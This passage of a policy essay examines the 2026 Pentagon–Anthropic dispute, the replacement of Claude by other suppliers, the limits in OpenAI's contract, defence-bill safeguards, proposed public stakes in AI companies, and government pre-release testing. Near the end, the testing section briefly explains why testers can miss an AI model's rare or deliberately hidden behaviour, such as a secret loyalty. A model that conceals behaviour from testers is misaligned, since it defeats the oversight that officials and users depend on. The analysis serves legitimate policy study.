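The government's principle is that elected leaders should decide military policy, within the laws that Congress makes. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Anthropic's two limits may be sensible, but another company might forbid using its model against a country where it has many customers. Commanders also need to know in advance what their equipment will do. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier that sells AI for essential military work but "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

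This is a strong argument against letting a company approve operations one by one, but it is less persuasive against limits both sides have agreed in advance. The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for some time before it asked for new terms. The argument also depends on the law already reflecting what voters and legislators want, and Amodei was concerned that Congress had not considered what AI makes possible. Government lawyers usually decide first whether a secret programme is lawful, and people who do not know they are under surveillance can hardly challenge that decision in court.

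Anthropic holds that a supplier may refuse to sell its work for purposes it considers wrong. If one supplier refuses, an elected government can still buy elsewhere, build its own system, or ask Congress for the power to compel supply. But officials have to find somebody willing, which takes time and may alert others to their plans. That check matters more if AI replaces the people who might otherwise have refused. Punishing one company for refusing can also discourage others from doing so. Several trade associations told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment without warning.

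The most serious objection is that Anthropic sold Claude for many military purposes and then tried to control the rest. Once the armed forces depend on a company's product, the company can disrupt their work by insisting on its terms, which a company that never sold to them could not do. Anthropic had unusual influence because it was the first frontier developer on classified networks. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from several suppliers and to settle the limits before it depends on any of them, but it does not justify banning a company that has offered to help the Pentagon replace it.

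Declining to buy from a supplier is also very different from formally excluding it. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. Exclusion did offer a way to remove Claude from other contractors' products, but only for military work. If refusing a government term were enough to justify exclusion, many ordinary disputes could become security cases. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would be a supply-chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider if it threatened to cut off a customer for not paying.

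### What refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic kept its restrictions. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, and nobody forced the company to retrain Claude. Davidson and colleagues were right that a government cannot change a contract on its own, but it could still punish the company for refusing to change it. The refusal did little to prevent the uses that Anthropic objected to, since OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. One developer's limits restrain the state only if its rivals set the same limits or cannot easily replace that developer.

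Anthropic could lose much more revenue from its other customers than from the Pentagon. It estimated that the full ban would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. The company had an interest in a high estimate, but more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the ban. Private income therefore gives a developer less independence than it seems to, because many private customers also sell to the government and will drop a supplier to protect their own contracts.

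Without Judge Lin's first order, which came 27 days after Trump's post, the damage would probably have been much greater. Anthropic could also afford two lawsuits and had a new model that officials wanted. A smaller developer might have accepted the Pentagon's terms before the deadline, and the public might never have heard of the disagreement.

A company that declines a use privately may also have less legal protection than Anthropic had, because Judge Lin's free-speech ruling protects public criticism but not the refusal itself. Without any public statement, the company would struggle to show that the government had punished its speech. It would have to rely mainly on the limits in the exclusion statutes, which are weak under the D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713.

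## 2026: several suppliers on classified networks

To do without Anthropic, the Pentagon needed other companies that could take over Anthropic's work. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business to run their systems on classified networks. It soon added Oracle.

### Eight agreements, three frontier developers

The systems will run on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, Noury reported in Military Times. The Pentagon uses Impact Levels to rank cloud systems by how sensitive their data is. Level 6, the highest on the published scale, covers information classified up to secret, but officials and contractors commonly use "Level 7" for top-secret systems. A model on these networks can process war plans and intelligence reports, and its developer may see very little of what users ask it.

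The Pentagon said the systems were for "lawful operational use" and did not immediately answer Noury's question about the financial terms. The phrase closely resembles the "any lawful use" term that Hegseth had required in AI contracts since January. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* assumes that the other seven companies accepted the same terms as OpenAI. Hegseth's order makes this likely, but outsiders cannot confirm it without seeing the contracts.

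The eight suppliers do different jobs, so not all of them compete with one another. Only three, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, were frontier developers, one fewer than in the Pentagon's 2025 agreements. SpaceX was on the list because it had taken over xAI, the maker of Grok. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also provide the computing that models run on, according to TechSpot. Reflection, a start-up that Nvidia backs, had not yet released a model. The companies are also financially connected, since Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and Nvidia sells chips to most of the others.

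Nvidia's agreement covers its Nemotron models, which are open, so users can inspect and modify them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that this improves security. Openness can help expose hidden faults, because outside experts can examine the models without the developer's permission. But the Pentagon could also run an open model on its own machines and retrain it, and Nvidia would have no practical way to withdraw it. A capable open model would therefore make the executive branch less dependent on any supplier's consent.

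The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, to about three million military, civilian and contractor staff in December 2025. It counted more than a million users by February 2026, including anyone who had tried the platform once. GenAI.mil started with Google's Gemini and added Grok and ChatGPT only on 31 August, a step that *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) calls long anticipated. Signing an agreement with a second supplier evidently takes much less time than giving staff access to a second model.

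### How long it took to replace Claude

Hegseth ordered the Pentagon on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with the company, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models. He expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). The process had taken 220 days, about five weeks longer than Hegseth allowed.

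Claude was probably hardest to replace in Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which the software company Palantir runs. Analysts use it to gather satellite images and drone footage, which they had Claude and other models search for possible targets. Officials also used the system to write one-page briefs for their superiors. A replacement model needs security approval, connections to the same data and new tests, because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another.

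Michael said all the Maven work had moved "months ago", but people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was still in use in the week before the October announcement, including in operations against Iran. Several described it as embedded in Maven. The BBC's account, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, relies partly on anonymous sources, and Michael had an interest in making the change look easy. Both accounts could be true if Maven had received a new model months earlier but some users had kept the old one. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, thought the delay showed that such models "are not just plug and play".

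The Pentagon does not appear to have published what the move cost. Some of that would be hard to find in any budget, since contractors had to rebuild their products and staff had to learn new tools. Michael said the transition had "been great". He said Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either.

Another official was less enthusiastic about the tools at work. Tasks that took four hours on government systems took this official 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. Much of the difference seems to come from the government platform, GenAI.mil, which did not let users build AI agents or connect it to their inboxes or other software. Replacing its models with Claude would therefore not have closed the gap.

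Seven months is fairly quick for replacing an important military supplier. NASA, by comparison, still had only one working American vehicle for its astronauts years after hiring a second company. The Pentagon's task was easier because several rivals had models of similar ability and Claude kept working while officials prepared the replacements. If a supplier cut off its model overnight, even two months might be too long for an army at war.

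Michael sensibly concluded that relying on one model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because the leading developer changes so often. Keeping several models connected to its systems would let the Pentagon replace the next supplier faster, but it would also weaken every supplier's bargaining position. Anthropic could refuse Hegseth's terms in February knowing that the Pentagon would need its model for months. A company that officials could replace in a week would have much less influence over how they used its products.

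### What OpenAI's contract limits

OpenAI has named three red lines for its classified work: no domestic mass surveillance, no autonomous weapons and no automated high-risk decisions. But the contract extracts it published around the time of the deal allow the Pentagon to use its system for all lawful purposes. They prohibit using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers.

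The surveillance ban is the stronger of these limits. Amodei was worried that the government can legally buy data about people that it would otherwise need a warrant to collect, and the ban closes that loophole. The meaning of "intentional" is still open to argument, because an agency might collect information on Americans while officially looking for foreigners.

The weapons limit depends heavily on other rules, mainly a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress. OpenAI has answered that its contract holds the department to the rules in force when it was signed. This would prevent a later secretary from loosening the limit,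 but it would not clarify the phrase.

Legal experts doubt that OpenAI's commitments mean much without explicit exceptions to the permission for lawful use, according to The Decoder. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the contract "80% safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI had just won business that his company had lost. But he was right that OpenAI had asked for less than his company had, since OpenAI's limit on weapons mostly repeats existing Pentagon rules.

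Several of the companies in the May agreements have said that the military will not use their technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. TechSpot reports that the Pentagon responded that such uses would be illegal and that companies should trust its oversight. This offers little reassurance about weapons, because the Pentagon's own directive allows autonomous weapons that pass a review. If the uses were illegal, the Pentagon could also have accepted an explicit ban in its dispute with Anthropic without giving up anything except the principle that suppliers do not set conditions.

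In practice, the Pentagon's lawyers decide first whether a use is lawful. OpenAI can disagree and, as a last resort, end the contract, but only if it finds out about the use. It says it keeps its own safety filters on the system and assigns engineers with security clearances, who are probably the most likely to notice a breach. The contract's "System Oversight" section is blacked out, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI or an independent auditor may inspect records of use, or what happens when the two sides disagree.

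The other protection is the model's training, which the Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates" would have weakened. OpenAI says it rejected that wording. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, told Biddle there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released records and the executed contract. An inspector cannot check whether the military has kept to the contract until someone establishes which text both sides signed.

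### Why several suppliers may expose an order but not stop it

Suppose an official orders four suppliers to help monitor opposition politicians, and each supplier independently objects with probability 0.3. The probability that at least one objects is

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁴ = 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76

An objecting company might expose the order by telling Congress, an inspector or the press. To block the order, however, all four would have to refuse, because the official needs only one willing supplier. The probability of that is

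0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008

or less than 1 per cent. On these assumptions, adding suppliers makes exposure more likely and blocking less likely. A single supplier would give a probability of 0.3 for both.

Real suppliers are not independent, and the result changes a good deal with other assumptions:

| Assumption | At least one objects | All four refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides independently, with probability 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.008 |
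| All four always decide the same way, with probability 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Fear of punishment lowers each probability to 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.0001 |
| The official asks one at a time and stops at the first yes | 0.30 | 0.008 |

Shared contract terms bring the suppliers closer to the case in the second row. If every contract permits lawful use, a government legal opinion that satisfies one company's lawyers will probably satisfy the others, and several suppliers would then provide little more protection than one.

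Shared cloud hosts have a similar effect. Several developers' models may run on one company's machines, under the same rules about who can see the records. If those rules keep developers from seeing how the military uses their models, none of them will learn enough to object. The host might notice an objectionable use and could stop several models at once, but it has its own large government contracts to protect.

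Fear of exclusion makes every supplier less likely to expose an order. The other suppliers had watched the government punish Anthropic. A company that expected the same treatment might comply, or it might decline quietly and hope that officials asked somebody else. Neither response would expose the order. Secrecy rules also discourage exposure, because an employee who reveals a classified order to a journalist may go to prison. The figure of 0.76 is therefore closer to an upper limit on the chance of exposure.

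The order in which officials ask companies also matters. If they ask one company at a time, the others may never hear of a request that the first accepts. The chance of an objection is then only the chance that the first company objects, so a sensible official would start with the most compliant one.

More encouragingly, the second row also implies that suppliers are far more likely to block an order if they all decide the same way than if they decide separately. A limit that binds every supplier could therefore be more useful than several companies' separate policies, provided that the official giving the order cannot waive it.

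### Safeguards in contracts and in law

One such common limit would be to train military models to refuse plainly unlawful orders, as soldiers must. This training works best for obvious cases, such as an order to fire on protesters. A model cannot reliably judge disputed legal questions, and a user could divide an unlawful task into steps that each look harmless. The Pentagon would also worry that a model might wrongly refuse a lawful order in combat. The D.C. Circuit has treated trained refusals as possible grounds for exclusion, so a developer would be unwise to add them without the Pentagon's written agreement or a law that requires them.

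Keeping good records is less ambitious and probably easier to agree on. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027, finished on 10 June, would require autonomous weapons to record the data and logic behind target selection. It would also require the Pentagon to keep a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. In its summary, the committee presents this as putting the department's existing review process into statute, which would prevent a secretary from abolishing it on their own.

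Such records are useful only if someone independent can read them. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal departments, already have broad access to departmental files. But the defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating sensitive operations, although the inspector must then report this to Congress. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did with several, including the Pentagon's, in January 2025. A law could instead require the Pentagon to send a copy of the records to a body outside the executive branch, but secrets could then leak from there too.

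The Senate draft would also require that people can supervise autonomous systems, intervene and take manual control. It would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it would not prohibit using AI to choose nuclear targets, as a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have done. These rules would help if a machine malfunctioned or chose the wrong target. They would do much less to stop a commander from deliberately misusing a machine that worked correctly, because they require a person to be in control but don't specify who.

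Limiting one official's authority would require a further check, such as approval from a second person whom the official cannot dismiss. Congress could require this for surveillance inside the United States or for removing a model's safeguards. Because a second approval would delay some urgent work, the requirement should probably cover only a short list of uses. Davidson and colleagues recommend dividing military command in a similar way.

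The draft is weaker on surveillance. It largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Arms Control Association finds its protections less specific than those in separate proposals by fellow Democrats Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly. The Republican majority accepted the Coons-Reed text, which suggests that broad rules on human control can win support from both parties. Enforcing those rules might be harder, because the Pentagon office that would check whether weapons work as intended faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

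The Senate draft would also help keep several suppliers available. According to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), it requires competition when the Pentagon buys AI models and cloud services, and aims to make systems work together so that no supplier can lock the department in. It would stop companies from training commercial models on government data, which might otherwise give existing suppliers a lasting advantage over newcomers. Another section, listed in *Senate Bill 4784* (Bill Sponsor, 2026), deals with adding alternative models to the Pentagon's generative AI platform.

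The House version has its own programme for reporting AI incidents, but it calls only for the Pentagon to review its policies on autonomous weapons. It would also let the department ban and remove certain AI platforms. This might be useful against a compromised product, but Congress would have to define the grounds for a ban carefully to avoid repeating the argument over Anthropic.

Both versions would make government-purpose rights the default for technical data and software, which would let the Pentagon give them to another contractor for government work. The Senate would limit this default to noncommercial products, while the House would apply it more widely unless the company proved otherwise. If courts decided that model weights counted as software, the House version might let the Pentagon replace a developer without losing its model. The change is part of a dispute over the military's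 right to repair its own equipment. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House committee, doubted that major reforms of this kind would survive in the final act, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

Congress would also learn more about the contracts, because the Senate draft would require the Pentagon to report other transaction agreements publicly in the same way as ordinary contracts. The reports would show who was being paid and roughly how much, but not necessarily the limits on use. Committees could ask the suppliers for those limits, or for their accounts of any dispute. Trump has made this harder by directing federal contractors to notify the White House of such requests and work with it on them, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. A company that wanted to warn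 Congress about an improper order would therefore have to involve the White House, even if the president had given the order.

None of these provisions was yet law late in 2026, when the two chambers were negotiating the final act. Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Senate committee, expected the chambers to settle the act at the same time as the defence budget, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. That gives the AI provisions a way to become law, but negotiators could also trade them away in an argument about spending.

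## Public shareholdings in AI companies, 2025 and 2026

The limits that Congress was negotiating in late 2026 would apply only to what the Pentagon buys. A shareholding gives the state a claim on the company itself until the state sells its shares. The state receives any dividends the company pays and gains if the shares rise in value. Some shares also carry votes in board elections, a board seat with access to confidential plans, or a veto over particular decisions. The state would still need a contract to use the company's models.

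### Which shares give control

| Type of holding | What the state gets | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | Dividends and any rise in value | None directly |
| Warrants | The right to buy shares later at a set price | None until the state uses them, though their conditions can discourage certain decisions |
| Ordinary shares | Dividends, any rise in value, and usually one vote per share | Depends on the size of the stake and on who holds the other votes |
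| Special or "golden" share | A veto over listed decisions, or the right to appoint a director | Can be large even if the state owns almost nothing |

A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI, so a state with 5 per cent of the ordinary votes would have little chance of outvoting it. A special share avoids this problem. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when it allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company. According to the R Street Institute, the Trump administration has since used it to stop U.S. Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

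### The Intel agreement

The main American precedent is the government's stake in the chip maker Intel. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, describes an agreement of 22 August 2025 under which the Commerce Department would pay $8.87 billion for up to 433.3 million ordinary shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company. The average price of $20.47 a share was below the market price. None of the money was new, since about $5.7 billion came from grants that the government had already promised Intel for building factories, and the rest came from a programme to make secure chips.

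The department also agreed to release Intel from most of its obligations under the grant agreement. It therefore traded enforceable conditions for shares that give it very little say in the company.

The government's Intel shares are ordinary voting shares, although commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said they would be non-voting, as OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) reported. The Commerce Department must vote them as Intel's board recommends, except on proposals that would break the agreement, make it hard for Intel to keep the agreement, or "materially and adversely impact" Intel's relationship with the government. The department has no board seat and no special right to information.

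The exception for relations with the government would matter a good deal at an AI developer. If shareholders proposed that the company stop selling to the Pentagon, the state could vote against the proposal even if the board supported it. On most other matters, the state's votes would go to the board, so a passive public stake can make a chief executive harder to remove. If the state holds 10 per cent of the votes, the board's opponents need 50 of the remaining 90 per cent, or about 56 per cent of the other shareholders' votes.

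Intel also gave the department warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. The department can use them only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which manufactures chips, falls below 51 per cent within five years. If the shares were then trading at $90, the department could buy $21.6 billion worth for $4.8 billion, mostly at the expense of the other shareholders. Intel's board could still sell the factories, but that potential loss would give it a strong reason to keep them.

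Intel's board agreed to the stake under some pressure. President Trump had called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, days before he announced the deal, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Trump said he had suggested the 10 per cent stake to Tan, who agreed. Intel warned its investors that the stake might cause trouble abroad, where the company made 76 per cent of its sales, because other countries might apply their rules on foreign subsidies. An AI developer with many foreign customers would face the same risk, and some customers might also worry about who could see their data.

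The stake has been very profitable so far. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that it was worth as much as $61 billion in 2026, then fell to about $41 billion. Trump said he "should have asked for more", according to a Reuters columnist. But the government lost roughly $10 billion on its earlier stake in General Motors, so one good investment is weak evidence that the public would profit from AI shares.

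### Three proposals for AI developers

On 5 June 2026 Trump confirmed that his administration was considering stakes in the leading AI companies, and spoke of making the public "a partner". *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a report that officials had been discussing the idea with Sam Altman for over a year. Under the proposal, OpenAI would donate shares, and a fund would pass on some of the returns to households. Nobody had announced how large the stakes would be or whether they would carry voting rights. Officials disagreed about who should benefit. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that the treasury secretary wanted to put the shares into savings accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund).

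In July the Financial Times reported that Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give the US government a 5 per cent stake (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). Asking every leading company for the same percentage would give officials less reason to favour one of them. It would also commit Altman's competitors to a deal he had proposed.

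A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, equal to 50 per cent of the equity of any company with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales. The shares would go to a fund run by a seven-member commission. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no party could hold more than four seats. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office's announcement, the commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt Americans. Companies like Google would also have to separate their AI businesses from their other operations within 90 days.

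The fund might own less than half of each company. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* points out that companies would have to pay the tax in newly issued shares. If a company has 100 shares and issues 50 more to the fund, the fund owns 50 out of 150, or a third. To give the fund half, the company would have to issue 100. With a third of the votes, the commission would need other shareholders' support to block most decisions.

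The difference also affects the payments to households. The bill sets the fund's annual payout at 5 per cent of its value. Sanders's estimate of $7 trillion for half the shares implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion altogether. With a population of 340 million, the payouts would be:

| Public share of the companies | Value of the fund | Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | $0.7 trillion | $35 billion | About $100 |
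| A third | $4.7 trillion | $233 billion | About $690 |
| Half | $7 trillion | $350 billion | About $1,030 |

These sums assume that the tax would not lower the companies' value, though it probably would. Companies that are still making losses rarely pay dividends, so the fund might have to sell 5 per cent of its shares each year to pay dividends to the public. After ten years it would have about 60 per cent of its shares left. A 50 per cent stake would have fallen to 30 per cent, and the public would have lost votes as a result.

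### What the government had signed by December

By early December 2026, no government stake in a frontier developer was publicly known to have moved past talks. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) had described Sanders's bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won control of the next Congress in November, but the bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* reported that Anthropic had promised in October to give 5 per cent of its shares to its own fund. The promise required shareholders' approval, and the state would receive none of the shares.

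The government had also made deals with many other companies. The Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* counted 41, of which 15 were complete, four were partly complete and 22 had only been announced. Congress had not voted for a general programme of such deals. Trump ordered plans for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but no formal fund exists, and the Cato analyst Tad DeHaven says an executive order cannot create one, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. The Senate's draft defence act would authorise the Pentagon to buy stakes until 2037, but only in suppliers of minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries.

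Trump was also considering a stake in Nvidia, whose chips most frontier developers need. He had not raised it with the company, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*, and Nvidia had no grants comparable to those the government had exchanged for shares in Intel. A stake in Nvidia might affect competition among developers more than a stake in any one of them if officials used it to influence who got scarce chips. But the president could already influence Nvidia without a stake. After its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down in November, the board reinstated him when Trump intervened, according to reports cited in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*.

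### China's special shares and many suppliers

The Chinese state has used special shares more widely. State-backed investors have taken stakes of about 1 per cent in subsidiaries of technology companies including ByteDance, Weibo and Alibaba, often with the right to appoint a director. At ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, the state's nominee took one of three board seats in 2021. ByteDance and Alibaba both develop advanced AI models, but these stakes seem mainly intended to control news, video and social media.

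Besides holding shares, the Chinese state can influence AI companies through Communist Party channels, security reviews, compulsory registration of models, and the allocation of computing power, according to the Cairo Review. The Review argues that Beijing has little need to take over a laboratory it can already steer, and that a takeover might drive away researchers and slow the work. This plausibly explains why China has no publicly known single state-run AGI project, although a secret one would be hard to rule out.

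China's military also buys AI from many suppliers. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 AI contracts from 2020 and found that most suppliers were private technology companies rather than traditional state-owned arms makers. A later study from the same centre, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), covered nearly 2,900 AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. The organisations that won the most contracts were state-owned firms and research institutes, but about three-quarters of the organisations with at least two awards reported no state ownership.

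These studies cover only contracts that the military made public, so they probably miss the most sensitive work. Many of the suppliers sell products such as drones or image-analysis software and have no prospect of building AGI. The findings are therefore better evidence of a competitive market for military AI than of several independent AGI projects. China has several capable developers, but they have little power to refuse the state. Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services, and a Chinese developer could hardly sue the army as Anthropic sued the Pentagon.

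India may take a more limited approach. Kalash cites reports that the Indian government could acquire a small stake in Sarvam AI in return for public support, including computing power.

### The dispute over public ownership

Supporters of public stakes want the public to share the gains from AI and to have some say over it. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) cites Volkswagen and Renault as companies partly owned by European governments, and criticises Trump for making his deals with little public debate. Non-voting shares would give people money but no say, and the say that comes with voting shares would go to whichever officials cast the votes.

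Kalash mainly wants to share the gains, but thinks a small stake could also make AI companies more legitimate to the public. He would limit or suspend the state's votes and bar ministries that regulate or buy AI from holding the shares. The companies would get no exemption from competition law, no preference in procurement and no automatic rescue if they failed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute rejects public stakes of any size because he expects officials to use them to favor particular companies and influence models' outputs. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. In October 2026, the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for full public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

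The effect of these shareholdings on the number of independent developers would depend mostly on whether the state held shares in some developers or in all of them. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, asks who would get a military contract if the Pentagon owned shares in one bidder and a competitor offered a better price. Altman's 5 per cent from every leading company would reduce this problem among those companies, but the state would still lose money if a newcomer took their customers. Sanders's tax would also put newcomers at a disadvantage, because their investors would know that they would lose a large part of the company once it reached $200 million in sales, whereas the established companies would already have paid.

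A fund that owned a large part of every developer could also get them all to slow down together, which would be hard for separate companies. Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down. That ability would help in a crisis, but companies with the same powerful shareholder are less likely to expose one another's misconduct. Full nationalisation would go furthest, because even if the state ran several laboratories, as it did with Los Alamos and Livermore, none would be independent of it.

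A small passive stake would probably make little difference to a developer's independence from the executive, since the government can already threaten it with contracts, permits and export controls. The stake might even protect the company slightly, because officials who banned its products would be damaging a public asset. Investors valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion in 2026, so a 5 per cent stake would have been worth nearly $50 billion, about 250 times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. Kalash worries that officials would then also have a reason not to investigate Anthropic or break it up. Holding the stake in a separate fund would reduce this conflict of interest only if the officials making such decisions did not care about the fund's returns.

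Thierer's best evidence about independence is U.S. Steel, where officials used their rights to overrule a business decision. This is a strong argument against special shares in AI companies, since a government that can veto a plant closure could get a similar veto over changes to a model's safeguards. It is a weaker argument against the passive holdings Kalash has in mind. However, Intel's agreement shows that a supposedly passive stake can include exceptions, and a president could negotiate broader ones next time without asking Congress. Thierer's own position would not make developers independent either, because the government excluded Anthropic without owning any of it.

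Public shareholdings would do least to increase the number of people who must agree before the executive branch uses AI. A shareholder's veto restrains the company but not a general who already has the model under contract, and a special share held by one minister would give that minister more power. Full nationalisation would remove the company's board and its right to refuse, so Congress would have to create new checks inside the state.

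Sanders's commission is the most serious attempt among these proposals to divide authority, because at least four people would normally have to agree on how to vote the shares. It would have no say over military use unless the issue came before the board or the shareholders, and its independence would depend on whether the president could dismiss its members. Since 2025 the Supreme Court has let Trump remove members of several independent agencies while they challenged their removal in court.

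## Testing, security help and the White House accord, 2024 to 2026

A government can test several developers' models and help to guard them without running any of the companies. Owning shares in a company would not show the government what the next model will be able to do, or keep spies out of a data centre. The United States and Britain were doing some of this testing and security work by 2024. In the autumn of 2026 the White House added an accord with six companies on how they should control their own models.

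### Testing before release

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The US Commerce Department opened a similar institute, which signed its first agreements in August 2024. Wccftech's *Sovereign AI Plays Officially Arrive* reported that these were memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic on safety research, testing and evaluation. The institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, but neither company was legally required to keep supplying them.

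A test before release usually has four steps:

1. The company gives the testers access to a nearly finished model, often through an interface like the one customers use and sometimes with safeguards switched off.
2. The testers set the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and compare its results with those of older models.
3. They send their findings to the company, which can fix problems before the launch.
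4. The company decides whether to release the model.

The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. The model solved 45 per cent of 40 public hacking exercises, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35 per cent. Such figures help officials track how fast the technology is improving, although the exercises are easier than attacks on real, defended networks.

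The institutes' work on safeguards has had more direct effects. OpenAI says American testers found two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent in 2025 that together let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. The company fixed them within one business day. British testers reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against helping people make biological weapons. Companies have good reason to want this kind of help, which is probably why voluntary testing has lasted.

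Testing is much less likely to find behaviour that is rare or deliberately hidden. If a model does something dangerous with probability p on each request, the chance that testers see it at least once in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of showing a behaviour on any request, 1,000 test requests have about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. A service that answers 10 million requests a day would produce it about 1,000 times. A secret loyalty that appeared only in particular circumstances would be even harder to find.

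Neither institute can stop a release. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and gave the British institute access only afterwards, which led 60 British politicians to accuse the company of breaking an earlier promise. Officials elsewhere in the government may have more influence, as the temporary restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 showed, but that influence did not come from a testing agreement.

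### The unpublished rules of August 2026

By May 2026 the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it examine their new models for cyber and other national security risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). President Trump asked for a common procedure in a June order, and officials presented one to the leading companies at the White House on 4 August.

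The administration decided not to publish the procedure. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together the main terms from other reports and from people who knew about the briefing. The procedure covers closed models (whose weights the developer keeps private) that are state of the art and present a national security risk. Nobody had clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, and a group of officials from several agencies reviews them for up to 30 days.

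Testing a nearly finished model avoids wasting time on a version that will change. But by then the company may have been using the model internally for months, and it has a launch date to keep. Officials who find a serious problem in the third week will be under pressure to accept a quick fix.

During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access. Nolan reads one reported term as limiting use of the model even by the company's own staff. Such a limit could stop a developer from using an untested model to do its research. For up to a month, it could also give a few officials freer use of the most capable model than the people who built it have. The risk of misuse seems small while the reviewers only run tests, but it depends on who reads the access logs, which outsiders do not know.

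Open models appear to fall outside the procedure. This spares smaller American developers some work, but some of them worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. The exclusion also applies to Chinese developers' open models, which worry US officials a good deal, although a Chinese company would probably not submit a model to an American agency anyway.

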